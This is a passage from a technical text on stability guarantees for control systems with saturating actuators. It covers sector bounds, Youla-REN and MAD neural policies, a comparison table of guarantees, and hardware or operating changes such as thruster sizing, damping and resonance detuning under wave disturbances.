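A clipped loop is hard to analyze exactly, so proofs often replace the clip with a sector bound. The applied action always has the same sign as the command and is never larger in magnitude. If the command never exceeds r times the limit, the applied action is at least 1/r of the command. The clip therefore acts like a gain that varies between 1/r and 1. If the loop is stable for every gain in this range, even as the gain changes, it is stable with the clip.

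If the command has no maximum, the fraction of it that the actuator delivers can fall toward zero, which amounts to no control. A proof for an unstable plant therefore has to restrict the plant to a region where the command stays within a known multiple of the actuator limit. If every undisturbed run that starts in this region returns to the target, the region is an estimate of the region of attraction.

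For example, suppose x stays within ±X in the unstable plant with the command u = −3x. The command is then at most 3X and the limit is 2, so the controller's effective gain is at least 2/X. The plant needs a gain above 1 to return to balance, which gives X < 2. This estimate matches the true recoverable region, but in more complicated plants the estimate usually covers only part of the region.

A persistent disturbance shrinks the region further. If x starts within ±1, this controller keeps it there under any disturbance of up to 1, and eventually brings it to within ±0.5. No such region remains once the disturbance can reach 4/3, so the guarantee ends at a demand ratio of 0.67, even though the actuator is still stronger than the disturbance.

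Stability proofs for neural policies treat the tanh units inside the network like saturating actuators, by bounding the ratio of each unit's output to its input. This ratio is 76–100% for inputs between −1 and 1, and 17–100% for inputs between −6 and 6. A wider range makes stability harder to prove, so a policy that often operates in the flat part of its tanh functions tends to have a smaller certified region.

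These proofs usually allow any disturbance below a stated peak, including a constant push, so they can't cover demand ratios above 1 on the free platform or the unstable plant. A proof that a controller can withstand a stronger wave must use the wave's frequency, or at least the fact that its force averages to zero.

### Policies that are stable by construction

Another approach is to limit training to policies that already satisfy a stability theorem. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a conventional controller that stabilizes the plant and an observer that predicts the next measurement. A learned network turns the prediction error, or "surprise", into an extra command. The network is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), the type whose memory resisted false signals on the robot arm. The policy is called a Youla-REN because the method builds on a classical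 result, the Youla parameterization.

The theorem for partly measured, nonlinear plants has four main assumptions:

- The conventional controller makes the plant forget its starting state, and small changes in the inputs produce proportionately limited changes in the motion.
- The observer has the same two properties.
- Without disturbances, the observer reproduces the plant exactly if both start in the same state.
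- The equations are sufficiently smooth.

Under these assumptions, training can't produce a policy that makes the motion grow without limit under a bounded disturbance. This guarantee is useful because instability may not appear in short runs. Barbara and colleagues compared Youla-RENs with networks that received the measurements directly, using a textbook plant whose optimal controller is known to be fragile. Some of the networks with direct measurements seemed stable during the 100-second training runs but became unstable in longer ones. The Youla-RENs remained stable throughout.

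The guarantee still allows two different responses to the same disturbance. In one of the paper's counterexamples, two runs with the same constant disturbance but different starting states never converge, though both stay bounded. An engineer therefore has to test a nonlinear plant from several starting states.

The theorem can cover saturation when the plant is stable and linear. The engineer can then leave out the conventional controller and treat clipping at the actuator limits as the last step of the learned network. Clipping never increases the difference between two signals, so the theorem still applies as long as the observer receives the clipped action. Each periodic disturbance then also produces only one steady response, which rules out jump resonance.

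An unstable plant doesn't have this protection. It needs the conventional controller, but once the actuator has a limit, that controller can't recover the plant from every state, so the theorem's first assumption fails. The free platform also violates this assumption, because a strong enough constant force pushes it away forever. One of the paper's experiments includes a control limit, but only as a heavy penalty in the cost function. The trained policy mostly stayed within the limit but sometimes exceeded it slightly, which a real actuator could not do.

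In *MAD* ("magnitude and direction"; Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025), a stable system uses the estimated disturbance to set the size of the action, while an ordinary neural network uses the plant's state to choose its direction. The network can't increase the action's size, so it can't destabilize a plant that is already stable. Clipping only makes the action smaller, so the argument still holds for a plant that is stable without control, provided the disturbance estimate uses the clipped action. If the plant needs a conventional controller to stabilize it, clipping that controller's command can break the guarantee.

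If the theorem assumes that the squared disturbance force, added up over all time, is finite, it covers a passing gust but not a wave that never stops. A continuing wave needs a version of the theorem based on peak force.

| Guarantee | Main assumption | Disturbances covered | Does it include the actuator limit? | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector bound | Known plant or range of plants | None, or any force below a stated peak | Yes, within the certified region | Return to the target, or motion within the region |
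| Youla-REN | Suitable conventional controller and observer | Bounded forces | For stable linear plants, with the applied action sent to the observer | Bounded motion |
| MAD | Plant stable alone or with a conventional controller | Forces of finite size in the chosen measure | For plants stable alone, with the applied action used in the estimate | Motion of finite size |
| Kim and colleagues' bound | Stable conventional controller | Those in its stability analysis | Only if that analysis includes the limit | Tracking error within an envelope |
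| Han and colleagues' bound | Disturbance changes at a limited rate | Smoothly changing torques | Only if the observer receives the delivered torque | Limited estimation error |

Bounded motion can be far too large for the job, so a proof is useful only if its bound is smaller than the error the job allows. For example, a plant on a spring with a damping ratio of 0.02 and a demand ratio of 1.4 has bounded motion whatever the actuator does, because the plant is stable and the disturbance and actuator forces are both limited. But if both forces push at the worst possible moments, the swing can reach 76 static deflections. Under a sine wave at resonance, the best controller could hold it to 3.2 static deflections.

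The proof of the Youla-REN theorem is correct, but its bound on the observer's error may also be much larger than any error seen in tests. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of an error that remains after one time step, so an α of 0.98 gives a factor of 50.

### Changing the hardware or the operating conditions

If even the full-knowledge baseline misses the required accuracy, the engineer has to change the actuator, the plant or the operating conditions. A modest increase in actuator strength can make a large difference near the 4/π threshold. In a 2.8-newton, 8-second wave, the free platform's smallest possible excursion is 0.54 metres with 2-newton thrusters. Making the thrusters 22% stronger lowers the demand ratio to 1.15 and this minimum to about 0.06 metres.

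A common rule of thumb, which Sarhadi cites, is to keep about half of the actuator's capacity in reserve. For this wave, that would mean 5.6-newton thrusters, which would add weight and use more energy. The reserve helps the controller correct late or mistimed pushes and handle stronger waves.

Passive damping removes energy from the motion without sensors, commands or timing. For the plant on a spring at resonance, doubling the damping ratio from 0.02 to 0.04 halves the smallest achievable swing at a demand ratio of 1.4, from 3.2 to 1.6 static deflections. The swing with the actuator off also halves. LIGO similarly uses passive isolation. Its mirrors hang from a series of pendulums that greatly reduce ground motion above 10 cycles per second, so the active controller has to resist only the slower motion.

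Moving a resonance away from the disturbance can be even more effective. If a structure with a damping ratio of 0.02 is hit by a wave at its natural frequency, making it 21% stiffer raises that frequency by 10% and cuts the uncontrolled swing to about a fifth. The engineer has to check the new frequency against all expected waves and their harmonics, since the stiffer structure may just resonate with higher-frequency waves instead.

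The remaining option is to limit the wave conditions in which the vehicle operates. The limits have to cover both wave force and period, because the smallest possible excursion depends on both, as the table in the test plan shows for the free platform. The permitted range for a real policy has to be narrower than that table allows, based on the force and frequency at which the policy fails in tests. The operator has to reduce that range if a thruster loses power.
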